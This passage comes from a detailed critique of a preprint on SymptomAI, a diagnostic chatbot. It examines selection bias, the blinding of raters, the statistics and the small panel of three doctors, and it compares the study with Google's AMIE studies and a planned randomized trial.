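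Participants could even have told the agent their diagnosis. The fixed and flexible agents asked about existing medical conditions, so a person with diagnosed asthma who described breathlessness could truthfully answer "asthma". The base agent was not instructed to ask this, which may explain some of the other two agents' advantage over it. The doctors would have benefited too, since they read the same replies. This problem therefore makes both the agents and the doctors look better at diagnosis than they would be with a new complaint, without clearly favouring either.

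The researchers could check this by scoring people who had seen a provider before the chat separately from those who reported a diagnosis two weeks later, and they probably already have the data to do so. If accuracy were much lower in the second group, the overall figure would be a poor guide to how the chatbot performs for someone who doesn't yet know what is wrong.

### People who took the list to their doctor

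The participants who hadn't yet seen a provider create a different problem, because they read the chatbot's five suggestions before their visit. The researchers didn't send the suggestions to anyone's doctor, but participants could have mentioned them. Fitbit had even presented the tool as a starting point for deciding whether to consult a doctor.

A man with chest discomfort might see acid reflux on the chatbot's list and tell his doctor that he thinks he has it, describing the burning after meals that the chatbot asked about. The doctor finds nothing alarming, agrees that reflux is likely and prescribes an antacid. The man then reports "acid reflux" to the study, and his report counts as a hit. The diagnosis may well be right, but it is not an independent test of the chatbot's list.

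This could bias the comparison in SymptomAI's favour. Participants saw the agent's list but not the lists written by the study's doctors, so only the agent's suggestions could influence the diagnosis. The effect would be strongest for conditions that doctors diagnose mostly from what the patient tells them, such as reflux, tension headache or anxiety. It should be weak for conditions diagnosed by a test, such as gallstones found on an ultrasound, because the agent's suggestion can't change the result.

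The list could also change how people worded their answers, even if they had been diagnosed years earlier. Someone whose doctor had said "a pinched nerve in your neck" might write "cervical radiculopathy" after seeing the term on the screen, which would make a match easier to recognise. For people who already had a diagnosis, asking about it before the chat would have avoided this.

These effects seem unlikely to explain all of SymptomAI's lead over the doctors, since many providers examine the patient and form their own view. But the effects all favor SymptomAI. Limiting the comparison to diagnoses made before the chat would remove the chat's influence on the visit.

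### Were the people with a diagnosis typical?

Breda and colleagues compared the people who reported a diagnosis with everyone else on age, gender, weight and type of illness, and concluded that there was no "detectable selection bias across demographics".

This claim is too strong, because the researchers' own tests detected differences in age (p = 0.0026) and gender (p < 0.001). They can reasonably claim that the differences were small. The age gap was largest at about 50, with people younger than this making up 68% of everyone who completed a conversation and 63% of those with a diagnosis. There was no significant difference in weight.

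Women were 68.3% of all participants and 76.9% of those with a usable diagnosis. 9.9% of the women had a usable diagnosis, compared with 6.5% of the men, so women were about one and a half times as likely to be included in the accuracy figures. The researchers measured this difference with Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and got 0.064. This low value can understate the difference, because V tends to stay low when one of the outcomes is rare, and only about one participant in eleven had a usable diagnosis.

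The researchers also trained a model to predict who would report a diagnosis, using the same characteristics together. They measured its performance by the AUC, or "area under the curve". The model scores each person on how likely they were to report a diagnosis, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reported one scores higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

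The model's AUC was 0.65. Given one participant who reported a diagnosis and one who didn't, it ranked the first higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is decent evidence that age, gender, weight and type of illness don't strongly determine who reports a diagnosis.

But the model had no information about how ill people were or how clear their symptoms were. Two women of the same age and weight might both have stomach pain that the chatbot attributes to gallstones. One has severe attacks after fatty meals, goes to hospital and is diagnosed within days. The other has a vague ache that comes and goes, and two weeks later she still hasn't booked an appointment. The model has no information that distinguishes them, but only the woman with the clear case is included in the accuracy figures. If this happened often, the scored cases would be easier than the rest even if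 the AUC were exactly 0.5.

Another weakness of the check on type of illness is that the researchers classified everyone's illness by the first condition on SymptomAI's own list, because most participants never reported a diagnosis. If the chatbot tended to give unclear cases the same labels as clear ones, the two groups would look more alike than they were.

Selection could also have made the scored cases harder. People with an ordinary cold often don't see a doctor, and a chatbot should find a cold easy to recognise. Leaving these people out would lower the measured accuracy, so 72.6% could be too high or too low for the whole group. The researchers could learn more by having doctors read a few hundred conversations from people who reported no diagnosis and rate how much information they contain. The doctors already rated the 517 this way, so the two sets would be directly comparable.

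## Comparing the agent's lists with those of three family doctors

Three board-certified family doctors reviewed the 517 conversations. They had more than 35 years of experience since residency (probably combined) in primary care, urgent care and academic medicine. The work took over 250 hours. With three readings per conversation, each reading took about ten minutes on average, including the questionnaire.

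### How the doctors worked through a case

The researchers first replaced the agent's diagnoses in each transcript with "[DDx Redacted]" (DDx is short for differential diagnosis). They kept the agent's questions, so the doctors could often guess what it had been looking for. They also left the participants' messages unchanged. Some participants had read provisional lists during the chat, and their replies could contain hints too.

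Removing every diagnosis from the conversations must have been tricky. In the one about the bladder infection, the agent named urinary tract infection in its list and again in its closing advice. Any diagnosis the researchers missed would have helped the doctors, so incomplete redaction can't explain why the agent did better.

Two doctors, the baseline doctors, then read the transcript independently and listed five candidate diagnoses in order. They had to make their best effort even if the conversation contained too little information. They were instructed to use only the transcript, without electronic tools such as Google Search, ChatGPT and Gemini. They also recorded how confident they were in their list and whether the conversation contained enough information to produce a plausible one.

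The third doctor, the rater, ranked the agent's list and the other two doctors' lists from best to worst. The rater received the lists in random order, and the researchers had cut all explanations, leaving only numbered names of conditions. The rater could read the redacted transcript but didn't know who had written which list or what diagnosis the participant had reported.

Breda and colleagues print the form that the raters used, with three sample lists that seem to be for a painful foot:

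| Position | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tendonitis | Osteoarthritis | Neuropathy |
| 2 | Stress fracture | Strain | Gout |
| 3 | Tarsal tunnel | Peripheral artery disease | Stress fracture |
| 4 | Referred pain | Achilles tendinitis | Plantar fasciitis |
| 5 | Neuropathy | Gout | Tendinitis |

After the ranking, the rater learned the reported diagnosis and marked its position in each list. If the participant had reported gout, the rater would mark "Not Present" for list 1, position 5 for list 2 and position 2 for list 3. Lists 2 and 3 would both count as correct for top-5 accuracy.

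The three doctors took turns in these roles. The researchers split the conversations into three equal parts of about 172 and gave each part a different rater:

| Part of the conversations | Wrote the doctors' lists | Ranked and scored all three lists |
|---|---|---|
| First third | Doctors 1 and 2 | Doctor 3 |
| Second third | Doctors 2 and 3 | Doctor 1 |
| Last third | Doctors 3 and 1 | Doctor 2 |

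Each doctor therefore wrote about 345 lists and judged about 172 cases, but never judged their own lists. The rotation also limits the influence of any one doctor's preferences. If doctor 3 disliked unlikely diagnoses, for instance, that would affect the ranking in only a third of the cases.

### Which list the raters preferred

The raters put the agent's list first in just over half of the cases. If the three lists had been equally good, it would have come first in about a third. With 517 cases, that difference is about ten times the size of a typical chance fluctuation, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck.

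Breda and colleagues give an odds ratio of 2.34 for this result. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A list with a one-in-three chance of first place has odds of 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 0.5. Multiplying by 2.34 gives odds of 1.17 for the agent's list, which corresponds to first place in 53.9% of cases.

They also report a Cohen's h of 0.42. Cohen's h measures the distance between two proportions, *p* and *p*₀, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 1:

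*h* = 2 arcsin(√*p*) − 2 arcsin(√*p*₀)

With *p* = 0.539 and *p*₀ = 1/3, the effect size is 1.65 − 1.23 = 0.42. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The agent's advantage in the ranking was clear, but its size was moderate.

Breda and colleagues put the share at 53.3% instead of 53.9% in a chart in the July announcement. Ties may explain the difference, because the form included instructions for raters on how to mark two equivalent lists. If both lists in a tie counted as first, a few ties would be enough to lower the share of all first places to 53.3%.

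Many ties would matter more, because they would raise the share expected by chance. If two of the three lists tied for first place in a fifth of the cases, a list no better than the others would be first or joint first in 40% of cases instead of 33%. A result of 54% would still be clearly above chance, so the missing information about ties doesn't undermine the finding.

The agent's list was ranked against two doctors' lists at once, so the one-third benchmark needs to be interpreted with care. The doctors' lists came first in the other 46% of cases, or about 23% each. The agent's list therefore came first more than twice as often as a given doctor's, but the rater still preferred a doctor's list in almost half of the cases. The preprint doesn't report how often the agent's list ranked above one particular doctor's, which would be useful to know.

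At this stage the raters didn't know the reported diagnosis, so the ranking measures how sensible a list looks to a family doctor, and a sensible list can still be wrong. For example, if someone has coughed for three weeks after a cold, a list that starts with post-viral cough, asthma and reflux looks excellent, even if the person turns out to have whooping cough.

### Which lists contained the reported diagnosis

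The agent also did better than the doctors when the raters checked the lists against the reported diagnoses. Breda and colleagues show the two top-5 accuracies only in a chart, but a press report in July gave them as 73% for the agent and 60% for the doctors. Those figures apparently come from the first version of the preprint, so the current ones may differ slightly. The 73% is plausible because the questioning agents averaged about 75%, and the small group with the base agent would lower the overall figure a little.

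The researchers compared the lists using McNemar's test, which is designed for two methods applied to the same cases. It uses only the cases in which one list was right and the other wrong, because the rest can't show which method is better. The test then determines whether one method was right in more of these cases than chance would readily explain.

The preprint's text doesn't include the underlying counts, but a reader can work out roughly what they must have been. A 13-point gap over 517 cases means that the agent was right in about 67 more cases than the doctor. With the reported odds ratio of 2.56, that gives the following table:

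| | Doctor's list right | Doctor's list wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's list right | 267 | 110 | 377 |
| Agent's list wrong | 43 | 97 | 140 |
| Total | 310 | 207 | 517 |

Only one side was right in 153 cases, and the agent was right in 110 of them, or 72%. The odds ratio is 110 divided by 43, or 2.56. If the two sides were equally accurate, each would be expected to be right in about 76 of these cases, and a split at least as uneven as 110 to 43 would occur less than once in a million times. This agrees with the reported p-value of below 0.001. The odds ratio of 2.47 that also appears for this comparison would put the agent's share at 71%, almost the same.

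On these figures, the agent was right about 1.2 times as often as a doctor (73% against 60%). The odds ratio of 2.56, which is easy to misread as "two and a half times as accurate", is much larger because it leaves out the 364 cases, about 70% of the total, in which the agent and the doctor were both right or both wrong. The 13-point gap is more useful to a patient because it means that if the agent and a doctor both read transcripts from a hundred people like these participants, the agent's list would include the right diagnosis for about 13 more of them.

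### Why the researchers repeated the test 1,000 times

McNemar's test could compare the agent's list with only one doctor's list per case, but each case had lists from two doctors. Entering both would count each of the agent's 517 lists twice, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. No one doctor's lists could be used throughout, because each doctor had written lists for only two thirds of the cases.

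The researchers solved this by picking one of the two doctors at random for each case and running the test. They repeated this 1,000 times with new random picks and reported the median p-value and median odds ratio. This seems the fairest choice, since always using the better or the worse of the two doctors would make the comparison unusually hard or easy for the agent.

The resampling probably caused a problem with the preprint's stated uncertainty. Breda and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.26 for Cohen's g, which is the agent's share of the deciding cases minus one half (0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22). This interval corresponds to a share of 68% to 76%.

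The published interval is too narrow for about 153 deciding cases. The ordinary formula gives an interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.29, or a share between 65% and 79%. An interval as narrow as the published one would require about 400 deciding cases, and the gap in accuracy would then have been over 30 points. The most likely explanation is that the published interval covers only the variation between the 1,000 random picks of a doctor. It would then leave out the larger uncertainty that comes from using one particular sample of 517 cases.

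Even after the correction, the agent was clearly more accurate than these three doctors on transcripts like these. Based on the counts in the table, the 95% interval for the gap in accuracy is about 8 to 18 percentage points.

### The lead was largest when the doctors were unsure

After finishing each list, the baseline doctors rated their confidence in it by choosing one of five statements, which ranged from the correct diagnosis being unlikely to appear on the list to its being the first entry. Breda and colleagues compared the agent with the doctors at each level of confidence. Both did similarly well when the doctors felt confident, but the agent was significantly more accurate when the doctors felt neutral or not confident (p < 0.001). In the July announcement, Breda and colleagues add that the agent's lead was greatest when the doctors were least confident.

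So the agent's overall lead comes mostly from cases in which the doctors said they weren't sure. Their confidence was a fairly good guide to whether they were right. In practice, an unsure doctor would normally ask another question or order a test, but the doctors in this study could do neither.

Breda and colleagues conclude that SymptomAI is "robust to factors that degrade human expert DDx performance and confidence". A simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that selecting cases where one doctor feels unsure favours the other. Suppose two equally good doctors, Anna and Ben, read the same hundred transcripts. Anna knows a lot about skin and little about joints, and Ben is the other way round. Most of the transcripts about which Anna feels unsure will be about joints, so Ben will do better on them. Anna will likewise do better on the ones about which Ben feels unsure, even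 though neither doctor is more robust than the other.

The same thing happens when researchers sort cases by the doctors' confidence and then compare the doctors with the agent. If they sorted by the agent's confidence instead, the doctors might catch up where the agent was unsure. Two doctors wrote a list for every transcript, so the researchers could measure how much of the pattern comes from the sorting. They would take the cases in which one doctor was unsure and check how far ahead the other doctor was. If the second doctor's lead was much smaller than the agent's, the claim of robustness would be much stronger.

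The sorting is unlikely to explain the agent's whole lead, since the agent was also ahead overall. Breda and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training text which illnesses are most probable for a given set of symptoms. This would help most with vague conversations. When someone mentions only tiredness and a headache, the best five guesses are the five diagnoses that people with these complaints most often receive. A language model could plausibly estimate those frequencies better than a person can.

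Doctors may also use a list differently. They are trained to consider dangerous conditions, even unlikely ones, so a doctor reading about chest discomfort might give two of the five places to a heart attack and a clot in the lung. That is good medicine, but it lowers top-5 accuracy if the person turns out to have reflux. The agents may have done this too. Counting the rare but dangerous conditions on both kinds of list would show whether this put the doctors at a disadvantage.

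The researchers go further and write that the model's performance across many conditions and styles of communication indicates reasoning "beyond mere pattern matching". They mention conversations with irrelevant symptoms or several illnesses at once, but they don't report separate accuracy figures for these. The comparison with doctors shows that the agent's lists were more often right, but it provides little evidence about how the model arrived at them.

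### Conversations with enough information

The researchers also sorted the conversations by quality, based on whether they contained enough information for an accurate list. In the highest-quality conversations, the agent was still more accurate than the doctors, and the raters preferred its lists most strongly. Breda and colleagues consider this the most rigorous form of the comparison because the doctors had the information they needed.

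The doctors' ratings of quality and confidence measured different things. For quality, they judged whether a conversation gave enough information for a *plausible* list, and for confidence, whether their own list contained the *correct* diagnosis. If a person described six months of aching joints, morning stiffness and tiredness in careful detail, a doctor could easily list five plausible diagnoses and still have no idea which was right. Such cases would count as high quality and low confidence. The agent's lead in the high-quality conversations may come largely from them, which would help explain why the agent and the doctors were about equally accurate where the doctors felt confident.

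It is also unclear who judged the quality. In the results, the researchers attribute the judgement to the raters, but the printed questionnaires show that the baseline doctors answered this question, just after writing their own lists. If their answers decided the grouping, it has some of the same weakness as the grouping by confidence. A doctor who can't think of a diagnosis may blame the transcript, and one who sees an obvious answer will probably find the transcript sufficient. That would tend to move the doctors' failures out of the high-quality group, which would make it more impressive that the agent kept its lead there.

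The text gives neither accuracy figures nor the number of cases for the high-quality conversations. It should have included both, because the researchers rely on this subgroup to argue that the doctors' inability to ask questions had only a subtle effect.

### Did the raters know which list was the agent's?

Breda and colleagues write in their results that the raters scored accuracy without knowing who had written each list. Their methods section describes a different order. Each rater first ranked the three unlabelled lists and was then told which one SymptomAI had written. The rater next judged how complete and appropriate SymptomAI's list was, and only then saw the reported diagnosis and marked its position in all three lists.

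If the methods section is accurate, the ranking was blind but the accuracy scoring was not. The researchers don't mention reshuffling the lists before the scoring, and the sample form has the same lists under the same numbers at both steps. Reshuffling wouldn't have helped much anyway, since a rater who had just studied the agent's list would recognise it.

Knowing who wrote a list could influence a rater when it takes judgement to decide whether a listed condition is clinically identical to the one the participant reported. In many cases it makes no difference because the match is obvious, as when the participant reported gout and "gout" is on the list. But suppose the person with the painful foot had reported "tendonitis". Lists 1 and 3 contain it under one spelling or the other, while List 2 contains "Achilles tendinitis", which is one particular kind. A strict rater would call that a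 miss and a generous one a match.

The influence could go either way. A rater might be generous to colleagues, or might be impressed by the agent after just ranking its list first. By the counts in the table above, for bias to make the difference statistically insignificant, the raters would have had to wrongly credit the agent in about 45 of the 110 cases where only the agent was marked correct. Errors on that scale seem improbable when many of the matches are obvious.

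The ranking also provides some reassurance, since the raters preferred the agent's lists before anyone told them which ones these were. But the blinding may have weakened over time. The description doesn't make clear whether the researchers revealed the agent's list after each case or only after all the rankings were complete. If they revealed it after each case, every rater had up to 172 chances to learn the agent's style. The agent might write full names such as "Interstitial Cystitis (Painful Bladder Syndrome)", while a busy doctor might type abbreviations such as "PAD" for peripheral artery disease, and removing the explanations wouldn't hide that difference. A common check is to have raters guess who wrote each list and see whether they do better than chance, but the questionnaire didn't include this question.

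### Three doctors stand in for the profession

The statistical tests in this comparison all treat the 517 cases, but not the three doctors, as a sample from a larger population. The p-value therefore applies only to whether the agent would still beat these three doctors if they read more transcripts of the same kind. The resampling doesn't change this, because it only picks between the two doctors who had already written a list.

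The number of doctors matters more than the number of cases for judging whether the agent would beat family doctors in general. Each of the three wrote a third of all the doctors' lists. Suppose two of them had a top-5 accuracy of 66% and the third, who was tired, careless or poor at this exercise, had 48%. The agent would lead the doctors' average of 60% by 13 points, but it would lead the two typical doctors by only 7.

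Suppose family doctors' accuracy at this task typically varies by about 7 points around the average for the profession. That figure is a guess, since nobody has measured it for transcripts like these. The average of three doctors would then typically be off by about 4 points, and including this uncertainty would widen the interval for the agent's lead from 8–18 points to about 4–22. This rough calculation suggests that the agent would probably still lead if other doctors were used, but perhaps by a different margin.

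The researchers could have narrowed the guess by reporting each doctor's accuracy separately. Three similar figures, such as 58%, 60% and 62%, would suggest that family doctors don't differ much at this task.

Studies of this kind often use small panels because doctors' time is expensive, but Google has used larger ones. It compared AMIE, its experimental medical chatbot, with 21 primary care doctors in conversations with patient actors. AMIE matched the doctors in its overall reasoning about treatment, and its plans were more precise and closer to clinical guidelines. The task was different, but the comparison depended far less on any one doctor's habits than a comparison with three doctors does.

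The rotation also left each case with only one judge, since the other two doctors had written lists for it. The study therefore can't measure how often two raters would have agreed, either on the ranking or on whether a diagnosis matched. This matters because a preference for the agent's list means less if another doctor would often have chosen differently. Having a fourth doctor rate even a hundred of the cases would have made it possible to measure agreement.

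The researchers have some data on how much the doctors who wrote the lists agreed. They could count how often both doctors' lists contained the reported diagnosis, or how often both doctors put the same condition first. The raters also scored the similarity of the three lists from 1 to 5. Breda and colleagues report none of these results in the text.

The preprint doesn't state who employed or paid the three doctors. It calls the baseline doctors "independent", which in context seems to mean that they worked separately from each other. Four of its authors provided clinical advice to the study, but it doesn't state whether any of them was also on the panel. A financial tie wouldn't make the doctors dishonest, and it could hardly have affected the blind ranking. It would matter more for the accuracy scoring, if that wasn't blind, and for the effort the doctors put into their own lists. Doctors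 need some motivation to still write a careful list for the three-hundredth case, whereas the model doesn't get tired.

The study could have used a larger, better panel without taking more of doctors' time overall. Its three doctors wrote 1,034 lists in total, and twenty doctors could have written the same number at about 52 each.

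## What reading a transcript leaves out of a doctor's work

The study cannot show that SymptomAI diagnoses better than the doctors who treat patients, because it used those doctors' diagnoses as the correct answers. In most cases, the provider who made the diagnosis had presumably seen the participant.

The comparison measured how well the agent and the reviewing doctors could work out from a chat what the treating provider had concluded after a visit. Errors in the reported diagnoses explain some of the doctors' misses, but many probably happened because the provider could question and examine the patient and order tests, while the reviewing doctors could not.

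### Someone else's questions

A doctor who reads a transcript may know what else to ask the patient but can no longer ask it. For example, a woman might tell the chatbot that she has had dizzy spells for a week and, when asked what makes them worse, answer "moving around". The chatbot then asks how bad they are and whether she has other medical conditions. A doctor would probably have asked which movements bring the spells on. If they come when she rolls over in bed and pass within a minute, the likely cause is loose crystals in the inner ear. If they come when she stands up, low blood pressure is more likely.

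This could favour the agent even though the doctors read the same words. The two free-questioning agents had instructions to ask the questions that would best narrow the possibilities they were considering, so a doctor with a different condition in mind may find no evidence for or against it in the transcript.

Breda and colleagues accept this limitation but "believe the effects are subtle". They point out that the agent kept its lead in conversations that contained enough information, and that in earlier research a conversational AI drew out symptoms about as well as doctors did.

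The lead in the better conversations does little to answer this objection, because the dizziness conversation would count as one of them. Any doctor could name five plausible causes of dizziness from that conversation, but one more question would have changed their order and perhaps which five were listed.

The belief that the effects are subtle also fits poorly with the study's finding about prompts. On the best reading of the figures, the same model was roughly 28 percentage points more accurate when it was instructed to interview people. If asking questions matters that much, who asks them could matter too. In favour of the belief, agents with standard questions and agents that chose their own had fairly similar accuracy, so the exact choice of questions may matter less than asking some sensible ones.

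The researchers collected more direct evidence on this. After writing each list, the doctors rated how much more information they would need to be very confident in it and wrote down any crucial questions they would have asked in the chatbot's place. The preprint's summary of the questionnaire results omits both answers. The researchers' reply would be much stronger if the doctors rarely had a question to add.

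The earlier research compared Google's medical chatbot AMIE with 20 doctors, using 20 actors who played patients in 149 scenarios. AMIE obtained about as much information as the doctors, according to Zbruc's *Google AI має кращий лікарський такт і ставить кращі діагнози, ніж лікарі*, a Ukrainian report based on *Nature*'s coverage. But everyone had to communicate by text chat, which the doctors were probably not used to. Alan Karthikesalingam, one of the study's authors, said the result "in no way means that a language model is better than doctors" at taking histories, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Is Google's healthcare AI more human than human physicians?*

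That research suggests that if doctors had typed their own questions to the Fitbit users, they might not have learned much more than the agent did. The evidence is only indirect, because Google had trained AMIE for medical interviews, while SymptomAI was a general model with a prompt. It also doesn't show what doctors would learn in an ordinary visit, where they can see and hear the patient.

Doctors' own interviews have faults too. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that physicians frequently miss key parts of a history and often interrupt patients within seconds. A hurried doctor may well ask less than a chatbot. To close the 13-point gap with the agent, the doctors would have had to correctly diagnose about a third of the cases they missed by asking their own questions. That is possible,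 but a lot to expect from better questions alone.

### Likely conditions and dangerous ones

The doctors may also have lost points by listing dangerous but unlikely conditions. The emergency physician Kristen Panthagani explains why doctors do this in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026), her critique of a *Science* study. In that study, AI models and two doctors read the records of 76 emergency patients and named up to five possible diagnoses for each. At triage and after the emergency team's evaluation, the model o1 was slightly more likely than the doctors to include the correct diagnosis or something very close.

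Panthagani objects that emergency doctors mainly aim to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. They therefore list deadly conditions such as a heart attack, even when heartburn is more likely. She suggests measuring how often the AI misses deadly diagnoses.

An example with invented numbers shows how much of a disadvantage this habit can be. Imagine 100 people who describe similar chest pain and have the final diagnoses in the table. One list names the five most likely conditions, and the other gives two of its five places to dangerous ones.

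| Final diagnosis | People | On the list of likeliest conditions? | On the cautious list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest wall pain | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| Acid reflux | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Anxiety | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| Chest infection | 8 | Yes | No |
| Asthma | 6 | Yes | No |
| Heart attack | 2 | No | Yes |
| Clot in the lung | 1 | No | Yes |
| Something else | 13 | No | No |
| **Top-5 accuracy** | | **84%** | **73%** |

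The list of the most likely conditions scores 11 points higher than the cautious list, but it misses all three people whose lives are in danger. Most doctors would prefer the cautious list, which catches all three, as a guide to what to check first.

This objection is weaker for SymptomAI than for the *Science* study. Panthagani is writing about emergency care, whereas SymptomAI's participants mostly had everyday complaints and its reviewers were family doctors. The researchers asked these doctors to "List 5 candidate diagnoses", without telling them to favour either likely or dangerous conditions. The next question on the form was whether the correct diagnosis was on their list, so after a few cases they probably understood that the aim was to include it.

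The doctors may still have saved some of their five places for deadly conditions out of habit. Their form had only those places and a box for general comments, while the questioning agents could put a warning in a separate notice about urgent care. But in the chest-pain example, giving up two places loses only 11 points, so doing so in every case still wouldn't explain the whole 13-point gap. Few doctors would save two places for deadly conditions when someone has a blocked nose or an itchy elbow, so the habit probably explains a small part of the agent's lead.

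Two of Panthagani's other criticisms of the *Science* study don't apply to SymptomAI, because its reviewers came from a suitable specialty and its agent conducted its own interviews. The *Science* study tested internal medicine doctors on emergency work and gave its models information that an emergency team had gathered.

### What a visit adds to the patient's story

A doctor who sees the woman with dizzy spells can do a test that takes about a minute: turn her head to one side, lay her back quickly and watch her eyes. If they flicker in a particular way, the loose crystals are almost certainly the cause. A blood test can show whether she is anaemic, and her records may show that she started a new blood pressure tablet the week before the dizziness began. A doctor who has known her for ten years may also know that she rarely complains, and so take the visit more seriously.

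Doctors get some information from being in the room with a patient. Palepu (2026), announcing a version of AMIE for video consultations that Google has tested only in simulations, mentions coughing, gait and visible discomfort. Neither SymptomAI nor the doctors who reviewed its transcripts had this information.

Breda and colleagues estimate that the history provides the basis for 75 to 80% of diagnoses, citing studies from 1975, 1992 and 2000. In the 1975 study, by Hampton and colleagues in Britain, doctors saw 80 new patients at medical outpatient clinics. They recorded a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history, then reconsidered it after the examination and the tests. The diagnosis after the history matched the one finally accepted in 66 of the 80 cases. The examination was useful in seven more cases and laboratory tests in another seven.

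Peterson and colleagues ran a similar study of 80 American outpatients in 1992. The history led to the final diagnosis in 61 cases (76%), the examination in 10 and laboratory tests in 9. The doctors' average confidence in the correct diagnosis, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 7.1 after the history to 8.2 after the examination and 9.3 after the tests. So even when an examination or test didn't change the diagnosis, it often made the doctor surer of it, which matters when deciding whether to treat someone or send them home.

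These studies measured what doctors could conclude from histories they had taken themselves, in person. The doctors chose the questions and could see the patient while asking them. In the 1975 study, they also had a letter from another doctor. The results support the view that a good conversation contains most of the information needed for a diagnosis, but they don't show that a text chat with a phone app contains as much.

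In the older research, outpatient doctors reached the final diagnosis from the history about 80% of the time, while the doctors who reviewed SymptomAI's transcripts did so about 60% of the time, with five guesses per case. The patients and illnesses were different, and doctors may be inclined to keep a diagnosis they have already settled on, which would raise the older figures. Even so, a gap this large suggests that a chatbot transcript lacks much of the value of a doctor's interview.

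### A study in which doctors saw the patients

Google has also tested AMIE on patients who then saw a doctor. Brodeur and colleagues ran this study from April to November 2025 at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They released a preprint in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study in October (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

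One hundred adults with an urgent care appointment chatted by text with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and gave them possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. Ninety-eight of them attended their appointment, in person or remotely. Most appointments were with a physician, and a few were with a nurse practitioner. The researchers sent these clinicians the transcript and a summary before the visit.

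Eight weeks later, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output reviewed each patient's records, including later test results and specialists' notes, and made the final diagnosis. This is a better answer key than SymptomAI's because it doesn't depend on the patient's memory and can correct a mistake made at the first visit. The AI may still have influenced it, since the clinicians who wrote some of those records could read AMIE's suggestions first.

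The final diagnosis was among the first seven entries on AMIE's list in 88 of the 98 cases, or 90%. It was among the first three in 73 cases and first in 55. The 90% isn't comparable with SymptomAI's 73%, which counts only the first five entries. Brodeur and colleagues also counted suggestions that were very close but not exact, whereas SymptomAI's raters required a clinically identical condition. AMIE also ran on a newer generation of Gemini, and the clinic had chosen patients with a single main complaint.

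AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in the 52 cases where no test had confirmed the diagnosis than in the 46 where one had. That makes sense, because a diagnosis made without tests depends more on the patient's story, which AMIE had heard. But in the unconfirmed cases, AMIE and the clinician could also have agreed on a wrong diagnosis.

For each case, three internists compared the quality of AMIE's and the clinicians' lists without labels showing who had written them. The researchers didn't score the clinicians' lists against the final diagnosis. The difference in quality wasn't significant (p = 0.6), but with 98 patients, the study could have missed a modest advantage for either side.

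AMIE's list was usually longer, so the researchers cut both lists to the length of the shorter one. This hid an obvious clue to which list was AMIE's and kept AMIE from getting credit just for naming more conditions. The evaluators were also asked to guess who had written each list, a check the SymptomAI study did not include. They guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. Brodeur and colleagues present the 59% as a sign that the blinding worked. But when the evaluators guessed, they were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the blinding was useful but imperfect.

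The clinicians had an advantage in the comparison because they could examine patients and look up their records, and many had also read AMIE's transcript. Clinicians returned a survey for 60 visits, and they had seen the transcript or summary before 44 of them. Some of the similarity between the lists may therefore come from clinicians borrowing AMIE's ideas.

Brodeur and colleagues wanted each side to work in its most natural way, so AMIE chatted and the clinicians saw patients. AMIE had no clear lead under those conditions. We would expect this result if SymptomAI led partly because doctors didn't have their usual sources of information. But the two studies used different systems, patients and measures, so this doesn't prove that SymptomAI's lead would disappear under the same conditions.

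The clinicians' plans for what to do next were more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004) than AMIE's, with no significant difference in appropriateness or safety. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, attribute these differences to the clinicians' extra information and their experience of working in that clinic. In the dizziness example, an AI that can't do the one-minute head test might suggest a brain scan and a hearing test to cover the same possibilities.

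The study also had unusually close supervision. A physician watched every chat live by screen sharing and could stop it if there was a risk of harm or if the patient was very distressed or asked to stop. No physician had to stop a chat. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the published paper reports one hallucination and five cases in which the supervisors gave clinical clarification. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care, so its safety record doesn't cover some of the riskiest conversations.

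One patient apparently became more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possible diagnosis. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that the clinician considered this somewhat harmful. Doctors can keep a frightening but unlikely diagnosis in mind without mentioning it until they have checked. A chatbot that shows patients its whole list can't do that, which is a reason not to have it copy a cautious doctor's list exactly.

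### A randomized trial in telehealth

All 98 patients used AMIE and then saw a clinician, so the Boston study can't show whether using AMIE improved their care. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge that it had no controlled comparison. Google has planned a controlled trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, which Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. If an ethics board approves the trial, it will recruit consenting patients across the country and compare AI in virtual care with standard practice.

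Such a trial could avoid the main problems of transcript review. The researchers could randomly assign patients to visits with or without the AI, and doctors could still ask their own questions and order tests as usual. The researchers could then count how many patients in each group got the right treatment, had to come back or ended up in hospital. These outcomes don't depend on the quality of a list of five conditions. But the February announcement doesn't specify the trial's outcomes, so it is unclear whether it will measure these.

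Accounts of its progress conflict. Google wrote in June 2026 that it had launched the study, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* called it "ongoing" in August. But in October, Báo Mới's *Thử nghiệm chatbot AI hỗ trợ bác sĩ*, a Vietnamese news report, said it had not yet begun. Google's account is more likely to be right. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

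The same Vietnamese report describes the trial as a comparison of visits with and without help from the chatbot. If so, patients in both groups will have a doctor. The trial could then show whether doctors who use the AI give better care than doctors who don't, but not whether the AI diagnoses better than a doctor.

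## Scoring the cases the doctors did not review

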